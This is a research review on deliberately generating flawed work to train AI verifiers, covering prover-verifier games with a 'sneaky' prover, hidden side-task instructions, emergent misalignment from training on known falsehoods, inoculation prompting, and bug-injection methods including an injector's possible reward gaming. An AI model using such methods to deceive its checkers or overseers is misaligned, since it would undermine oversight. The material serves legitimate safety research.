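Editing comes closest to matching hidden instruction when the flaw is a side task. Someone can add "We recommend Supplier A's materials" to a sound report in a few seconds, and the result may be almost the same as what a generator would write for a modest side task. In that case editing is the better choice, because it also leaves a clean original. Instruction is worth using when the preference for Supplier A affects which suppliers the report compares, on what terms, and how it explains the programme's failure.

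AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their developers. Evaluations in this field also give a model a secret aim alongside its assigned task.

### Proxy failures

Often, nobody can confirm the flaws that developers most want a verifier to catch. For example, a model might slant its research advice towards a goal of its own in a subject where no human expert could tell. Developers can instead train on a proxy failure, a substitute flaw they choose because they can confirm it is there.

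Leaving out the pupils who left serves as a proxy for self-serving analysis in general. The developer has the pupils' records, so a short program can calculate the average for all hundred and compare it with the figure in the report. If the report gives 8 and the records give 4.8, the report contains the flaw. The check is easy because the developer knows exactly what to look for and has information that the verifier may lack.

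A proxy should be easy to check, and finding it should take the same kind of work as finding the real failure. Omitting the pupils who left meets the second requirement well, because a reader catches it by asking which pupils are missing, and any biased sample calls for the same kind of question. Catching a planted spelling mistake teaches a verifier nothing about bias, even though the mistake is easier to confirm.

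A convenient check can spoil a proxy. For example, a program can confirm the side task by searching the report for "Supplier A", but if the name appears only in flawed reports, the verifier can learn the same search and use the name as a style cue. To prevent this, the developer can change the supplier from one report to the next and include sound reports that recommend a supplier for good reasons. Finding the name then no longer proves that the flaw is present, so the check has to test whether the evidence supports the recommendation.

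A secret aim must be specific before anyone can check it. "Make the programme look good" could become "conclude that the programme beat the comparison group", used with data where a full count shows that it didn't. The generator still chooses its own method, and a script can check the conclusion. Requiring a particular result can lead the generator to fudge, so the developer should also check that the summary follows from the tables.

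Whether the false assumption leads to a wrong conclusion depends on the data as well as the instruction. If the forty leavers had also gained 8 points, the average would be 8 with or without them, and a report that left them out would reach the right conclusion by a bad method. The developer can check the records before the generator writes anything and keep only the datasets in which the false assumption changes the answer.

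## Rewarding a generator for convincing wrong answers

Telling a generator to be wrong doesn't make it convincing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard science questions from GPQA Diamond. Sonnet received the correct answer, chose a plausible wrong one and defended it to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not know about the deception. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet's prompt also said that the verifier was a smaller model and told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), but the difference could easily be chance.

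Reinforcement learning can make the flaws more convincing. The generator writes many solutions, and training makes solutions like the highest-rewarded ones more likely. If the highest rewards go to wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, the generator learns to write flaws that the verifier misses. SPC trained its sneaky generator this way to alter one step of an existing solution. A generator that writes the whole solution can put the flaw anywhere, and the reward affects where it does.

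### One model in two roles

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built a game of this kind, though not to plant flaws. They wanted a capable model to write solutions that people can check, a property they call legibility. When they trained a model only to answer school mathematics problems correctly, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

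Their remedy builds on a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and others. A prover writes a solution and a weaker verifier judges it, which encourages clear solutions. But the prover could also learn to make wrong answers convincing, so the game includes a role that deliberately produces convincing wrong solutions to train the verifier.

One model from the GPT-4 family plays both prover roles, depending on its prompt. In the "helpful" role, it explains the solution to a user. The "sneaky" prompt adds a paragraph headed "dishonest mode", which instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out. The paragraph also warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer stays the same. The verifier sees only the problem and the solution, so this paragraph is a hidden instruction and the sneaky prover is a generator.

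The problems are school word problems with known answers, including 100,000 that ChatGPT wrote. The verifier in the main experiment took about a thousandth of the computing power that went into pretraining the prover. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on one half of the problems. It learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the untrained prover and by the provers of earlier rounds.
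2. The prover trains on the other half, in both roles, and the verifier scores its solutions.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models go back to their original weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Only the data carry over from one round to the next, so the verifier starts afresh each time with a larger variety of deceptive solutions to learn from.

### The verifier's loss and the prover's rewards

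Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution. The indicator c(x, z) is 1 if the final answer in z matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1, and its loss is

l_V = ½ E[ l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x))) ]

Here h(x) is the helpful solution, s(x) is the sneaky one, E is the average over problems, and l is a penalty that is zero only when the score equals the true label. Half of the loss comes from misjudging helpful solutions and half from misjudging sneaky ones.

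In practice Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier on pairs. For a correct solution z⁺ and an incorrect solution z⁻ to the same problem, the loss is

−log σ( V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻) ) + λ V(x, z)²

V is a score that can be any number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term is about 0.13 if the correct solution leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the scores centred on zero.

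The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and on an indicator q, which is 1 when the solution suits the assigned role. The helpful role requires a correct answer, and the sneaky role requires a wrong one.

For the sneaky role, q tests whether the solution is actually wrong. A program compares the final answer with the known one. The check is this simple only because every problem has a known answer, which most reports and plans lack. Because q covers only the final answer, it counts a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning as correct, and it doesn't record where a wrong solution went wrong. The game therefore produces labels for training a model to judge whether a solution is correct, but not the reference descriptions of flaws needed to train it to write critiques.

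The theory places two conditions on the reward. Any solution that suits the prover's role must earn more than any solution that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, more convincing ones must earn more. Kirchner and colleagues analyse a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. They prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts them, and no prover can get an incorrect solution accepted. The proof assumes provers that can carry out any strategy, so it guarantees nothing about real language models.

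They tried two main rewards. The signed relative convincingness reward is

R = (2q − 1) · V′(x, z) if V′(x, z) > 0, and R = −1 otherwise

V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. Otherwise, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution suits the role.

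The correctness-gated convincingness reward is

R = V(x, z) if q = 1, and R = −2 otherwise

The verifier's scores almost never fall as low as −2, so under this reward the prover must give the kind of answer its role requires before the verifier's score counts.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions to one problem, with an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Gated reward |
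|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong, very convincing | 2 | +1.5 | 2 |
| B: correct, fairly convincing | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| C: wrong, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D: wrong, very unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both rewards favour A, but under the gated reward even the clumsy wrong solution D earns more than the correct solution B. Under the signed reward, C and D earn less than B, so the prover gains little by being wrong unless it is also convincing. The signed reward worked better, even though it breaks the theory's first condition by allowing a role-suited solution to earn less than an unsuited one.

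### Verifiers became harder to fool

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. This could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role, some with the signed reward and some with the gated one. A third kind simply maximised the verifier's score.

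These attackers also took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Larger verifiers were harder to beat. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attacker beat a verifier from any round after the initial one within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attacker could beat it until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks are far from complete, and they have no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

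The game failed at both extremes of relative model size. When the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust. Poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures. Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. If so, a developer who trains a verifier against a copy of the same model may gain less from the game.

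### The flaws became subtler and more local

The early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes. In one, a question about leftover lemonade prompted a long ramble about why anyone would sell lemonade. A later solution had only one error. In the problem, two flatmates must paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon, so they need 2.875 gallons and must buy 3. The solution adds up the area correctly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to 4. The remaining steps are correct, but because of the extra gallon, the solution has each flatmate paying $100 instead of $75.

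To measure the change, Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The lowest rating in a wrong solution stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still find the flaw. The average rating rose from round to round, which means that more of the surrounding text was sound and the flaws had become more localized.

This result is discouraging for a developer who wants non-local flaws. The generator could have built a whole solution on a mistaken idea, but the rewards pushed it towards the kind of flaw that an editor could have planted. The final answer has to be wrong, which takes only one error, and every other unsound sentence risks a lower score from the verifier. School problems make this easier because they end in a single number. A report with no single answer might offer fewer such shortcuts, but nobody has run this game on long reports.

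The developer can build the desired flaw into q. For the reading programme, q could be 1 only if the report excludes the forty early leavers from its sample throughout. Changing one figure in the summary would then earn no reward.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could supply flawed work for training critic models, a job that OpenAI's contractors did by hand for CriticGPT. Their evidence that its flaws mislead people is weak. It comes from an early pilot in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. The contractors judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, but their accuracy remained fairly high. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could have caused the decline, though practice would have worked against it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed", but their abstract reports the decline without that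 warning. The main human test, with 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgements, found that the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge, but it did not include the sneaky solutions.

### Why the gated reward did worse

With the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between the first and third rounds and began to rise only from the fifth, so the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Within each round, the prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to make them convincing.

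Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed distinct styles. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong, so style would then predict the label. The example scores suggest how this could happen. In them, a wrong solution in an odd style still earns more than a correct one, so the prover has little reason to keep the two roles alike.

They looked for such cues by training a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the signed reward, the score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training, whereas small models had done poorly at spotting CriticGPT's planted bugs.

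The explanation is plausible but unproven. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the gated reward worked once the stylistic differences were removed, and they acknowledge that it might have needed more rounds or better settings. The small model is still a useful test because it takes little compute. If it can easily distinguish a generator's instructed work from its ordinary work, the verifier can probably use the same cue.

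### Separating the solver from the writer

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a drop known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. They divide the helpful prover's work between a solver, which is trained to get the right answer and then frozen, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The verifier faces both a faithful translator and a sneaky one.

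The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong, so its q is 1 when its answer matches the solver's. A convincing translation raises its reward when the solver was right and lowers it when the solver was wrong. The sneaky translator's q is 1 when its answer differs from the known correct answer, as in the original game.

The sneaky translator receives the problem, the solver's finished solution and the correct answer, and its prompt lets it follow the solver's reasoning or write its own flawed solution. If the solver was right, the translator can edit the solution by changing one step, or discard it and generate a new one. If the solver was wrong, the translator can pass on the error in a cleaner form, in which case the "planted" flaw arose naturally. The record shows only that the final answer is wrong, so a developer who wanted one kind of flaw would have to sort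 them afterwards.

Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translators, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion for the verifier. They measured accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3 |

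The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with the ordinary game is less certain. Kim and Lee ran their own version of that game, with much smaller models and several changes, and its prover lost far more accuracy than Kirchner's did. They acknowledge that this prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of the loss.

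They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, and the solutions they print give some reason to doubt it. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the answer is the total, 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution is shorter than its earlier version, but it goes from today's 126 books to the answer without showing the addition, which a reader would want to check.

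The sneaky translator's solution to the same problem stops at 126 and gives that as the answer. Every step is correct, and the solution fails only because it answers a different question. This is the local-global gap that Chu and colleagues define, and it is a much less local flaw than a wrong division. At the start of training, the sneaky translator had reached 168, called that the number for today alone, and added yesterday's books again to get 210. One example can't show a trend, but it shows that a reward for convincing wrong answers can also favour an omission.

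### What the training does to the generator

A developer may also want to use the generator for honest work. In Kirchner's game, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because training the sneaky prover also changed the helpful one, which shared its weights. Kim and Lee's solver avoids this problem because it finishes training before the sneaky role begins.

Lower accuracy may not be the only harm. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly elsewhere, for example by expressing hostility to humanity. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on harmless falsehoods can have the same effect if the model doesn't believe them.

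The researchers produced their data much as a developer produces flawed artifacts, by prompting a model to answer questions wrongly, with one natural-looking slip and no hint of the error. The questions covered school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model then rewrote each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong every version was, and the researchers divided the answers into five levels. An answer at the lowest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

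They also checked that each instruction had worked. In mathematics, they kept an answer only if its final number differed from the correct one. In trivia, GPT-4o sorted the answers into refusals, correct answers, answers that hinted at the deception, and confident wrong answers, and the researchers kept only the last group. They then removed the instruction and trained Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open model, on the questions and answers alone.

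The trained models next answered unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the model's disbelief in the answers it trained on. General ability stayed largely intact, so the models had not simply broken down. They stated the wrong answers in response to open-ended questions, but in multiple-choice tests they still gave the true answer a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think that asserting what it still represents as false makes a model misaligned, but their evidence is mostly correlational.

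The mild end of the scale is the relevant one for planted flaws, because a verifier learns little from absurd errors. A generator trained on subtle errors may therefore run a smaller risk. But the early solutions in Kirchner's game were often blatantly wrong, and a generator that knows the correct answer could disbelieve even a subtle error.

A second experiment compares two ways of teaching the same falsehood, for example that Britain voted in 2016 to remain in the European Union. The "instructed" prompt tells the model to give incorrect answers based on this claim and never to acknowledge that it is false. The "immersive" prompt describes a world in which Remain won, and the consequences, and tells the model it knows this is true. The researchers again removed the prompts before training and used twelve facts that the original model clearly believed.

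The instructed version caused more misalignment for all twelve facts on one set of test questions and for eleven on the other. After the immersive version, the model usually believed the true fact less, so it had less to contradict. By analogy, a false assumption backed by a coherent story may be safer to train into a generator than a plain instruction to be wrong.

Developers can't rely on screening the data to catch the problem. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in each false-fact dataset it checked, compared with 76% of a set of bad medical advice. A method that measures traits such as dishonesty from the model's internal activity responded to the falsehoods, but did not reliably predict which version would cause more misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend checking whether a trained model believes a new fact,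 as well as whether it can state it. They did not test any treatment for the misalignment.

Their results may not carry over to a sneaky prover. They trained Qwen and Gemma models to imitate fixed answers, and did not try reinforcement learning or other model families. They also removed the instruction before training, whereas the sneaky prover always has it in the prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

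That difference could matter a lot, because two groups found in 2025 that a model generalises less from bad examples if the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour. In their method, called inoculation prompting, the developer adds the request to every training example and removes it when the model goes into use.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first demonstrated the technique with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from these answers. When the training prompt included the statement that the model always speaks Spanish, GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

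They then trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, one of them insecure code. Adding a prompt that called the model a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour. For the insecure code, a milder prompt also reduced misalignment. It said that the model's code often has a subtle error but that the model is otherwise helpful and honest. A similar prompt that didn't mention the error had no such effect. The milder prompt closely resembles the hidden instruction a developer might give a generator of flawed code.

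Tan and colleagues suggest that the model already predicts wrong answers when the prompt requests them, so training on those answers is less likely to change how it behaves in general. *Knowingly Wrong* fits this account, because its models learned to give wrong answers to people who had asked ordinary questions.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the method preserves useful skills. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer and failed on other inputs. The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same programs without the request. With two of the four requests tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training.

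The wording of the request matters, sometimes unpredictably. In a test on flattery, asking the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than asking it to "respond" that way. In general, a request worked better if it brought out the bad behaviour before training. A developer can therefore try several hidden instructions on the untrained generator and prefer those that most often produce the intended flaw.

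Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to follow requests for the bad behaviour. This is partly an advantage for a generator, which is supposed to produce flaws on request. But one of those two models also became more willing to follow other harmful instructions.

The sneaky prompt in Kirchner's game is similar to an inoculation prompt because it openly asks for a flawed solution throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues did not measure misalignment, so it is unknown whether the prompt protected the prover from it. The two 2025 studies trained models only by imitation, but Tan and colleagues cite work by Ariana Azarbal and others, who found that a similar method can reduce cheating in reinforcement learning.

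Inoculation can also leave the behaviour tied to a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented marker word in place of a plain request, found that all three cues it tested increased misalignment after training on risky advice but made no difference before it.

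This matters when the developer asks the trained generator for sound work. The brief for an honest bus report differs from the brief for a slanted one only in the hidden instruction, so it closely resembles the briefs the generator was trained on. Some of the slant could reappear in the honest report, and the developer would then train the verifier to approve it.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries a repair that trains the model to answer as it would without the inoculation prompt, even when the prompt is present. If the repair worked, it would also stop a generator from planting flaws on request, so it makes sense only after the generator has written all the flawed work the developer needs. It is simpler to train a separate copy for the sneaky role and use it for nothing else.

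## Deliberate bugs compared with bugs from a changed task

Developers can also get flawed work from a model without asking for a flaw, by giving it an ordinary task that is hard to do well and keeping the results that turn out wrong. This approach suits software because most large projects have automated tests, short programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. A change that breaks a test has probably introduced a bug. Researchers have used this method to compare bugs a model planted on purpose with bugs it introduced while trying to do something else.

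The models in these studies learn to repair bugs, starting from a bug report or a failing test that indicates something is wrong. A verifier has to determine whether anything is wrong, so the results are only indirect evidence about training verifiers.

### BugPilot: planting a bug or adding a feature

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *BugPilot*, using 128 open-source Python projects. They gave one of two instructions to a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 in both cases.

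- In BugInstruct, the agent had to plant a subtle bug that broke at least one existing test and that nobody could reliably find by reading the code. The prompt told it to separate the cause from the symptom and allowed it to change several files.
- In FeatAdd, the agent had to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. The prompt asked for a complex change, with related edits in at least two files.

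A program then ran the project's tests. If any failed, Sonwane and colleagues kept the result as a bug, and a model wrote a bug report from the test output. If they all passed, the agent had to continue until a test failed. The FeatAdd bugs are therefore accidental, even though the procedure was set to run until one occurred.

To compare the two kinds as training data, Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,621 successful repairs of bugs from two older collections. They then trained separate copies on about 1,200 more repairs of either BugInstruct or FeatAdd bugs. Finally, they tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

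| | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Length of the change, in tokens | 435 | 4,376 |
| Bugs fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Bugs fixed by GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Bugs fixed by GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified after training | 49.9% | 51.9% |

Sonwane and colleagues conclude that unintended bugs are harder, more varied and more useful for training than deliberate ones, but the figures support this less firmly than they first appear to.

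### What the BugPilot figures measure

The difference in size is a poor measure of the flaws because a FeatAdd change contains the whole feature, and the bug may be one wrong line in it. About half of the files were new, about half of the lines were documentation, and the prompt required at least two files. The deliberate bugs are closer in size to the real ones in SWE-bench Verified, where changes average 1.2 files and 394 tokens. The length of Claude's successful repairs would have been a better measure of how far each flaw spread.

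Some FeatAdd "bugs" may not be flaws. In one example, the agent added a technology category to Faker, a library that produces made-up data for testing. An existing test failed because it compared the available categories with a fixed list that didn't include the new one. In another example, the failing test printed a message congratulating the developer on improving a colour contrast and asking for the stored values to be updated. In both cases the new code may be fine and the test out of date, in which case the "bug" label would be wrong.

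Which kind of bug is harder to fix depends on the solver. Claude and GPT-5 both fixed a smaller share of the FeatAdd bugs than of the deliberate ones, while GPT-4o fixed a smaller share of the deliberate bugs. Since GPT-5's gap is similar to Claude's, Claude probably didn't do badly on FeatAdd bugs only because they were its own mistakes. A bug in a large new feature can also be hard to fix simply because there is more unfamiliar code to search.

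FeatAdd bugs, like bugs from real projects, were spread over ten categories more evenly than BugInstruct bugs. Most BugInstruct bugs involved outdated or shared data, or code that altered data it should have left alone, but so did nearly all the examples in the BugInstruct prompt. The prompt may therefore be a simpler explanation for the difference, and more varied examples might have produced more varied bugs.

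The training result is the most relevant to a developer, but the gain is only two percentage points, or about ten problems out of 500. The BugInstruct copy scored the same as the model before the extra training. Copies trained on more bugs from the older collections reached 50.5% and 50.7%, so FeatAdd's lead over ordinary extra data is little more than one point. The scores are useful only for comparing the copies with each other. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the problems it audited had faulty tests.

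FeatAdd mainly made the model more consistent. Over three attempts at each problem, the FeatAdd copy solved 39.4% of the problems every time, compared with 33.0% for the BugInstruct copy. The BugInstruct copy solved slightly more problems at least once (65.0% compared with 64.4%).

A smaller model did not benefit in the same way. When Sonwane and colleagues trained a 14B version of Qwen3 to imitate repairs of FeatAdd bugs, its score fell from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of bug raised it to 42.2%. They did not report a 14B model trained on BugInstruct, so the two kinds of bug can be compared directly at only one model size.

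The most relevant results for non-local flaws come from the 40 test problems whose solutions involve more than one file. The 32B model solved 0.8% of them before the extra training, 1.7% after training on FeatAdd and 2.5% after training on more bugs from one of the older collections. With three attempts per problem, that is one, two and three successes out of 120, far too few to show a difference.

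### SWE-smith: the same contrast inside one function

That older collection, from *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), includes a cleaner version of the same comparison. In one method, a model received a function (a small named unit of code) and instructions to add errors to it. In another, the model saw only the function's first line and written description, and had to rewrite the code without being asked for a bug. In both cases, Yang and colleagues kept the result only if it broke an existing test.

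They also used two methods that don't depend on a model's idea of a bug. In one, a program made random changes by rule, such as removing a condition or swapping an operator. In the other, a model undid an improvement that developers had made. The last column shows how a 7B model scored on SWE-bench Verified after it trained on 507 repairs of each kind.

| Method | Attempts that broke a test | Median lines changed | Score after training |
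|---|---|---|---|
| Add errors on request | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% (±1.5) |
| Rewrite from the description | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| Random changes by rule | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| Undo a past improvement | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% (±1.7) |

Asking a model for errors produced the most bugs, but they were the least useful. The problem may lie in the errors a model chooses when asked for a bug. Honest effort can't fully explain the difference, because random changes trained the model about as well as rewriting did. Size can't fully explain it either, since the random changes were only five lines long. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) similarly argues that prompting limits the variety of bugs to what a general model already knows about them. It therefore trains the bug generator on real past fixes.

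Rewriting also costs more. Each attempt cost 3.93 cents, compared with 0.38 cents for a request to add errors. Counting the attempts that broke nothing, a usable bug cost about 11 cents by rewriting and 0.7 cents by request. Both are cheap compared with the hours of skilled labour spent on tampering for CriticGPT.

In blinded comparisons, *WitnessGym* (2026) found deliberately planted bugs difficult to distinguish from historical ones. But bugs that look realistic aren't necessarily good training data, since a three-line error can look natural and still teach a model little.

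### Four origins for the same task

BugPilot's two groups of bugs differ in the surrounding code as well as in how they arose. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, removed the difference in surrounding code by collecting four faulty programs for each of 127 short programming tasks. People made the first by planting one to four small edits in a correct solution. The second and third were genuine failed attempts by two models. People made the fourth by editing a model's failed solution and leaving it faulty.

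GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the bugs that people had planted in correct code, but only 19.7% of the weaker model's honest failures and 17.3% of the stronger model's. When it could also read the output of the failed tests, it still repaired 67.7% of the planted bugs, but its repair rate on the honest failures rose to 44.9% for the weaker model and 50.4% for the stronger one.

A likely reason is that an edited program still contains most of a correct solution, so the fixer can infer what the missing piece should look like. An honest failure can start from a misunderstanding of the task that shapes the rest of the program. A fixer with the same misunderstanding finds nothing to repair until a test result contradicts it.

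One task, for example, asked for an analysis of "the sum of rows" in a table of numbers. Both models added the rows together, which gives one total for each column, but the tests required one total for each row. The person who planted a bug in the same task changed a setting from the correct value of 1 to 10. A reader can question the 10 by looking at that line alone, but has to reconsider what the task meant before questioning the totals. The models' error therefore resembles the kind of flaw that a false assumption should produce. However, the task's wording allows either reading, so the error may lie in the task itself, which is a weakness of such data.

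These programs are single functions, so the results don't show how misunderstandings spread through a large project.

### Self-play SWE-RL: three ways to ask for a bug

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), every planted bug was deliberate, but the instructions differed. One 32B model from Meta played both injector and solver. The injector planted a bug in a real project and removed or weakened some of the tests that would catch it. The solver then received the missing tests and had to repair the code.

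Wei and colleagues compared three prompts for the injector:

1. The direct prompt asked for bugs and gave little guidance on what kind.
2. The removal prompt told the injector to delete substantial pieces of code but keep the project running.
3. The combined version alternated at random between the removal prompt and one that told the injector to undo past changes, such as bug fixes, using the project's recorded history.

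Under the direct prompt, the injector settled into trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, even though the prompt required changes to a minimum number of files. The solver did worst when trained on bugs from the direct prompt, better with removal, and best with the combined version, which gave it gains of 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems.

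Those gains compare the trained model with its starting point. The differences between the prompts were smaller, and Wei and colleagues call them "subtle but meaningful". They also estimate a typical standard error of about 2 points when comparing models on SWE-bench Verified. That is roughly the size of BugPilot's lead, although BugPilot averaged three runs, which reduces the error.

The result weakens the idea that a bug has to be accidental to be useful. An injector that deletes a component causes damage deliberately, but its task is more specific than "add a bug", and a one-line change doesn't complete it. Removal and reversal are also edits to a finished artifact, so the developer keeps the clean original.

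Wei and colleagues added a check that BugPilot lacked. For each file that the injector changed, a program restores only that file and runs the tests again. If no failing test now passes, the program rejects the bug, because that file may have nothing to do with it. Applying this check to FeatAdd would show how many of the 4.2 files mattered, but it would also reject some non-local bugs. If two files depend on the same wrong rule, and every failing test passes only when both are correct, restoring either file alone would fix nothing and the program would reject the bug.

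Their system also includes accidental bugs. When the solver fails to repair a project, its attempt becomes part of a new problem for it to solve. Wei and colleagues argue that these second-order bugs resemble the mistakes developers make, but their comparisons don't isolate how much these bugs contribute.

### How developers reward an injector

A reward can make planted bugs harder, but a hard bug need not be realistic or non-local. In Wei's system, the injector earns −1 if the bug fails the checks. Otherwise the reward depends on s, the proportion of the solver's attempts that succeed:

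r = 1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1, and r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

The formula favours bugs that are difficult but not impossible. With eight attempts, a bug that the solver fixes once earns a reward of 0.775, and one that it fixes four times earns 0.1. But the solver learned almost as well when Wei and colleagues gave the same reward to every bug that passed the checks. They suspect that a single success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the injector to learn from it what made a bug good.

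They also describe how an injector could exploit the formula. It could add code that fails at random and scramble the rest of the project so that nobody could find that code. This would fix the solver's success rate at whatever level gives the injector the highest reward. The injector could also keep making one narrow kind of bug more and more obscure. The solver would learn little of value in either case. They advise basing the bugs on a wide range of real code and keeping the injector close to its original instructions during training.

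Choi and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem. They trained one model both to edit bugs into correct programs and to fix them, and rewarded it for bugs of medium difficulty. It drifted towards bugs that broke the tests but didn't resemble real ones, and it lost some of its early gains on bugs written by people. They then rewarded the generator for bugs similar to a reference collection and mixed some of the reference bugs into the fixer's training. The average repair rate over the four kinds of bug rose from 29.1% to 36.1%. Either change alone raised it by less than two percentage points.

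In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reward the injector for bugs that the current student model can learn from. They first checked 63 planted bugs that the student had tried to fix four times each. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on 3. Their reinforcement learning compares successful and failed attempts on the same bug, so the student could learn nothing from these 50 bugs (79.4%).

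Their solution brings in a second model as a teacher. A valid bug earns the injector a reward of 1 in two situations:

- The student fails all four attempts, but the teacher succeeds in at least two. The student then learns by imitating the teacher's repairs.
- The student succeeds in some attempts but not all, and the teacher succeeds more often. The student then learns by reinforcement from its own attempts.

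The injector earns no points for any other valid bug. It loses 1 point if the project no longer runs or the damage is catastrophic, and 0.4 if the project runs but the change breaks other rules. It loses no points for a harmless change that breaks none of the intended tests.

After the final round of training, the student scored 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7%. Liang and colleagues' own version of Self-play SWE-RL took the same model to 29.1%, or 29.9% with a teacher's help. The advantage comes from the whole method, including how it chooses problems for the student, so it doesn't show what the injector's reward alone achieved.

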